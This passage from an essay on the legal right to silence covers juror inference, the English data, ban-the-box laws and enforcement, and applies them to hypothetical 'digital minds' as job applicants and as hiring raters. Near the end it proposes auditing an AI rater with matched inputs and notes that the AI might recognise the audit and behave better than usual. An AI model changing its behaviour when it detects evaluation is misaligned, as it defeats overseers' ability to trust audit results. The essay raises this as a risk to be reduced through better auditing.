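Another logical difficulty, which Bibas and Van Kessel both raise, is that jurors who believe those who speak because the guilty stay silent should also conclude that silent suspects are guilty. In the example with 1,000 suspects, all 750 guilty ones are silent and all 250 innocent ones speak, so an observant juror would be certain that a silent suspect was guilty. For the right to work, the juror must count speech in a suspect's favor while still treating a silent suspect as only 75% likely to be guilty before hearing the witness. If jurors can't do this, the guilty lose their reason to be silent and start lying again.

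Seidmann and Stein assume that jurors either do not learn about a suspect's silence during questioning or follow the instruction to ignore it. They argue that the English data support this assumption, because a law allowing jurors to hold silence against defendants should have changed little if jurors had always done so. Suspects spoke more after 1994 but did not confess more, which fits a switch from silence to false stories. But those who began to speak might also have included innocent people who would previously have stayed silent on their lawyers' advice. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, concludes that the best data reject rival models but not this one. Stein (2008), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent: A Response to Critics*, also defends the theory on legal grounds, arguing that no other theory explains all the case law on the subject.

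Results differ in other models. The economist Günther Lang finds that the right to silence has no effect on either rightful or wrongful convictions. Leshem argues that it directly helps some innocent suspects, because silence is safer for them than speaking. An honest person may fear, for example, that a mistaken witness will contradict her. These suspects are closer to the bookkeeper's position, since she is also silent.

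The evidence from England shows fairly clearly that people respond to how others may interpret their silence. It is much weaker on whether protecting silence makes honest speech more believable, because nobody can easily count the innocent people juries believed or disbelieved.

### Enforcing a rule about someone else's reasoning

A ban on asking is relatively easy to enforce because the applicant is usually a witness to the question. Under the polygraph law, the Department of Labor can take employers to court and impose penalties, and applicants can sue on their own. A ban on reading guilt into silence is harder to enforce because an applicant who refuses to answer doesn't know what the company concluded from her silence.

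Ban-the-box laws show how a ban on asking can fail when it doesn't stop employers from guessing. Employers could comply and still use race to guess whether an applicant had a criminal record, in effect replacing a question everyone could see with a guess hidden from the applicant. That was already illegal, but in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr observe that bans on racial discrimination have historically been difficult to enforce.

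Courts have more control over jurors than a regulator has over a company. A judge can stop the prosecutor from mentioning the defendant's silence and tell the jury to ignore it. But jurors can see that the defendant did not testify, and they deliberate in private and do not have to give reasons. The two dissenting justices in *Griffin* emphasized this, and doubted that a judge's comment on the silence added any real penalty.

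A law against reading guilt into silence can fail because people doubt that it will be enforced. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) presents a model in which a right to silence changes how many defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants prefer to claim to be innocent. Similarly, a law that forbade companies to penalize silence might have little effect on digital minds that did not trust companies to obey it.

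Regulators can look for patterns in a company's decisions without knowing what anyone there was thinking. They could copy Agan and Starr's method and send the company matched applications, some from minds that declined to offer proof and others from minds with no proof to offer. If the company accepted 50% of one group and 40% of the other, a regulator would need nearly 400 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This might work for a large employer, but a firm that hires one bookkeeper every five years makes too few decisions to test this way.

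### When the receiver can be audited

If the company uses a digital mind to choose among applicants, an auditor could test whether an applicant's silence affects its ratings. The auditor could give two copies of the mind the same application, one with a note that the applicant had declined to offer proof and the other with a note that the company does not accept proofs, and compare the ratings. A human recruiter would remember the first version when she read the second, but each copy of a digital mind can start fresh. The auditor could also test all 800 applications in an afternoon, even for a firm that hires once every five years.

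This audit examines the mind's behavior, so it doesn't rely on the mind's account of its reasons, which may be incomplete. Attestation could then show that the company was using the version that had passed. The company would also have to let that version make the decision, because a human manager who made the final choice after seeing the ratings beside a list of who had offered proof could make the same private inference again.

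An audit could miss an indirect inference. If most silent applicants are human, a mind that has learned to distrust silence might mark down anyone with a career history that only a human could have. It would still pass the test with the two notes, because the career history is the same in both versions. The auditor would need further comparisons in which only the signs of being human changed. This is the ban-the-box problem again, but here the auditor can test for it by varying one detail at a time.

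The mind might also recognize the audit and behave better than usual. A company could reduce this risk by saving real applications and letting the auditor rerun them later with one detail changed. Directly inspecting the mind's reasoning would be better still, but nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to do this. Until then, regulators could check an AI's treatment of silence more thoroughly than a human's, though not with certainty.

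The theory of the right to silence might be more realistic when the receiver can be audited. Jurors may be unable to believe the people who speak without also suspecting the people who don't. A company could design a digital mind that can, by having a copy that never learns that proofs exist rate the silent applicants. Applicants could check the design, which would bring them closer to the complete confidence that the 2005 model requires.

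The law could also be more precise with an audited mind than with a juror. A regulator could tell the mind to rate silent applicants slightly above its own estimate, which would reduce the silence penalty with little loss of accuracy, whereas nobody can sensibly tell a juror to hold silence against a defendant a little. Or the law could require only accuracy. Suppose a company overestimated how many minds can prove their intentions, and so rated silent minds too low. An auditor who knew how silent minds had performed elsewhere could make the company correct the mistake, which would also benefit the company.

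Companies might resist audits for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. But if most companies could easily show that they treated silence fairly, applicants and regulators would begin to suspect those that did not show it. Companies would then face the same pressure to prove their conduct as the applicants they judge. Those with human recruiters could not provide that proof, because a recruiter has no way to show how she read an application. A law meant to protect human bookkeepers could therefore give companies a reason to replace their human recruiters.
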